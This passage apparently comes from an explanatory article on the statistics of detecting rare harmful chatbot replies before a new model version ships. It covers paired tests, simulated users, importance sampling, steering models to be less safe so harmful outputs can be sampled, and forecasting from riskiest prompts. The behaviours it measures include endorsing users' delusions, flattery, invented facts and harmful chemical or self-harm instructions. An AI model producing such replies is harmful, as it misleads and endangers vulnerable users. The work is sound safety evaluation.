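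The same test applies to OpenAI's 13 direction forecasts. The simulation and the difficult prompts were both right in seven cases and both wrong in one. In the other five, only the simulation was right. The P value is 6.3%, so the simulation's lead of 12 to seven isn't quite significant. Without the three extremism cases, for which the difficult prompts yielded no prediction, the methods differ in only two cases (own arithmetic).

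How much pairing helps depends on how often the versions fail on the same prompts. If p₀ and p₁ are the failure rates of the old and new versions, and both fail on a share p₂ of the prompts, the share on which they differ is

p(differ) = p₀ + p₁ − 2p₂

For rare behaviors, the number of prompts needed for 80% power is then approximately

n ≈ 7.85 × p(differ) / (p₁ − p₀)²

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses an equivalent formula and points out that the minimum detectable effect therefore depends on which two systems are being compared, as well as on the number of questions. For a doubling from 5 to 10 per 100,000, the formula gives these sample sizes (own arithmetic):

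| Chance that the new version also fails where the old one failed | Prompts on which they differ, per 100,000 | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 15 | 471,000 |
| 10% | 14 | 440,000 |
| 50% | 10 | 314,000 |
| 80% | 7 | 220,000 |

Pairing can cut the required sample by half or more if failures recur on the same few prompts, but it does not reduce it if failures are scattered at random, since the two versions will then almost never fail on the same prompt. A company can estimate the overlap by having the old version answer the same prompts twice. This also checks the whole procedure, because any change the test reports between two samples from one model is a false positive. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a check.

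*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that the randomness in a model's answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging several replies to each prompt can therefore increase power, which is useful when a company has few suitable conversations.

Testing a new version only on prompts where the old version failed in live use makes the new version look better than it is. Suppose the two versions are identical, and a failure recurs 30% of the time when the model answers the same prompt again. The new version will then fail on only about 30% of the collected prompts, which looks like a 70% improvement. To avoid this bias, both versions have to write fresh replies. Even then, the test can't find prompts on which only the new version fails.

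### How users' reactions change the conversation

Deployment simulation replaces a single reply, so everything before it comes from a conversation with the old model. The method could therefore miss much of an increase in harmful replies that build on one another, such as when a chatbot gradually talks someone deeper into a delusion.

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 messages introduce a delusional belief. The old model endorses one of the 100, and that user then sends ten more messages about the belief, half of which also get an endorsement. The total is six bad replies. A new model endorses two of the 100 opening messages. Those two users each send ten more messages, and the new model also endorses half of these, so its total is 12. But a replay tests the new model on the old model's conversations, which contain only one user who kept writing about the belief. It would find two bad replies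 to opening messages and five to later ones, so the total would appear to rise from six to seven rather than to 12 (own arithmetic).

In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, which is some evidence that the problem is small for most of their 20 behaviors. The evidence is weaker for delusions, because a simulated user may not become attached to an idea the way a real person in a manic episode does.

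Simulated users can work well for simpler tasks. In *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), the Brazilian bank Nubank had a language model play customers asking about their cards and replying to the bank's assistant. Across four released versions of the assistant, failure scores in 250 simulated conversations per version correlated highly with scores in 1,000 real ones, though four versions is a small sample. The bank later screened 29 model configurations this way and ran a live A/B test of the one it chose. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human rose by 8.8 percentage points.

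Someone who is slowly losing touch with reality is much harder to simulate than a customer whose card hasn't arrived, because the customer wants something definite and it is easy to tell whether they got it. A company could check its simulated users by having them talk to the old model and seeing whether conversations escalate as often as they do with real users. Even accurate simulated users wouldn't show whether people would bring different problems to the new model or use it more, both of which an A/B test can measure.

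### Importance sampling

A random replay sample has the same problem as an A/B test when failures are very rare, because most replies contain none. Importance sampling draws more of the cases where a failure is likely, then gives each one less weight to correct for the oversampling.

Suppose 0.1% of conversations involve a user who feels persecuted. The chatbot feeds the delusion in 4% of those conversations and in 0.001% of all others, so the overall rate is about 5 per 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain 0.5 cases on average. The company instead takes 5,000 conversations from each group:

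- Persecution conversations make up 0.1% of real use but 50% of the sample, so each gets a weight of 0.1/50, or 0.002. The 5,000 should contain about 200 cases, which contribute 200 × 0.002 = 0.4.
- The others make up 99.9% of real use and 50% of the sample, so each gets a weight of about 2. The 5,000 should contain 0.05 cases on average, which contribute 0.05 × 2 = 0.1.
- Adding 0.4 and 0.1 and dividing by 10,000 gives 5 per 100,000, the correct rate.

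The estimate for the persecution conversations is precise, with a standard error of about 7%. A random sample would need about 5 million conversations to produce as many of those cases. If a new version doubled the failure rate in these conversations from 4% to 8%, replaying about 550 of them with each version would be enough to detect the change, while a random sample would need about 687,000 (own arithmetic). The company would still have to search its records for suitable conversations, but sorting messages by topic costs far less than generating and grading new replies.

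The example also shows how the method can fail. About 95% of such samples would contain no case among the ordinary conversations, and the estimate would be about 4 per 100,000. In the rest, a single case with a weight of 2 would raise it to about 24 per 100,000 (own arithmetic). The estimate is right on average but usually a little too low and occasionally much too high. If most failures happened in conversations that the company had wrongly classed as ordinary, the estimate would usually miss them and still look precise. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could use this kind of sampling to reach rarer failures.

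Early work on language models used much simpler outputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often random inputs would make a small model choose one particular token (a word or part of one) as its next output. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, using about 4.3 billion random inputs, but let each estimation method run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that made the token more likely, gave the best estimates overall.

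Wu and Hilton also tested methods that don't need to find any failure. One splits the model's internal activity into two parts, assumes they vary independently, and recombines them to create billions of artificial examples. It was more accurate than random sampling but less accurate than importance sampling, and it might still work when failures are too hard to find by searching. The tests covered only single tokens from models with at most four layers, a much simpler case than a chatbot giving advice about self-harm.

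### Harmful replies that appear once in thousands of attempts

A chatbot can answer a message safely a thousand times and give a harmful answer the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this by sending 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% got at least one. The number of attempts can also change which model looks safer. Llama gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 attempts.

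Generating 10,000 replies to every message takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They changed a model's internal activity to make it less safe, collected replies from this altered model, and weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the altered one. If the altered model writes a given harmful reply once in ten attempts and the original once in 10,000, the reply gets a weight of 0.001. A few replies get enormous weights if the altered model differs too much from the original, so the researchers blended the two models' predictions or had the original write everything after the first few words.

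The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, although the researchers tested only 20 leading prompts for each. Its advantage over ordinary sampling was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

Small changes in wording had large effects. For one request about demeaning people because of their gender, Llama's estimated chance of giving a harmful reply was about one in 7 million. One of 25 paraphrases raised it to about one in 700. Ordinary sampling with 10,000 replies can't confirm the lower estimate because it would almost never turn up a harmful reply. But the variation is a reason to distrust any safety test that uses only one wording of each question.

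This method needs access to a model's internal workings, which OpenAI and Anthropic have for their own models. Applying it to a replay would be harder, because 500 replies to each of 200,000 messages would mean generating and grading 100 million replies (own arithmetic). A company would first have to pick out the risky messages. The researchers tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. They describe estimating these rates on a realistic mix of ordinary messages as valuable future work.

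*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) searches for rare failures in stages, without access to the model's internals. The first stage might find the most severe 10% of results, the next the most severe 10% of similar cases, and so on, so that three stages reach a failure with a probability of one in 1,000. With as few as 200 replies, the method could estimate how often a model produces extremely long output. But it needs a severity score that rises gradually, and its prompts are computer-generated strings of tokens, so its probabilities don't measure how often real users would see the behavior. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar staged search to a model's internal activity.

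### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

All of these methods measure failures in a sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a small sample of prompts to predict how a model will behave on a much larger number. It starts with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it shows the behavior. The highest of these probabilities rises with the number of prompts, because a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually risky prompt.

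The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for each prompt in a small sample, such as 1,000.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. The highest of 1,000 scores is a one-in-1,000 event, the second highest is a one-in-500 event, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to one in 100,000 or beyond.

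Extreme value theory, the statistics of records such as the worst flood in a century, gives some reason to expect a straight line. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. On the line, the exponent shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, in this case by a third. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7% (own arithmetic). A company that tested 1,000 prompts and never saw the model fail could still learn that somebody will probably find a prompt that works about once in 60 attempts.

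Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, with generated prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most tests they used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests, the larger set had up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the small one. The line also fit reasonably well when they generated many full replies and counted the ones with useful instructions.

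A company may care more about the total risk than about the worst prompt. If each of 100,000 messages has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a given failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63% (own arithmetic), even though no single message is particularly dangerous. The company can estimate this total from the same extrapolated line.

The forecasts depend heavily on a few prompts. In the example, if the riskiest prompt in 1,000 had an elicitation probability of 10⁻³·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 would be about 6% instead of 1.7% (own arithmetic). Jones and colleagues also assume that the small and large sets contain the same mix of prompts. They did not test what happens when users change their behavior, for example because a new model is better at something or has refused a request.

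An error of up to tenfold is acceptable when a single failure would be enough to stop a release, but it is far too large for deciding whether a new version gives unsafe self-harm advice twice as often as the old one. To detect that change, a company still has to count failures under both versions, though in a replay it can concentrate on the conversations where failures are most likely.
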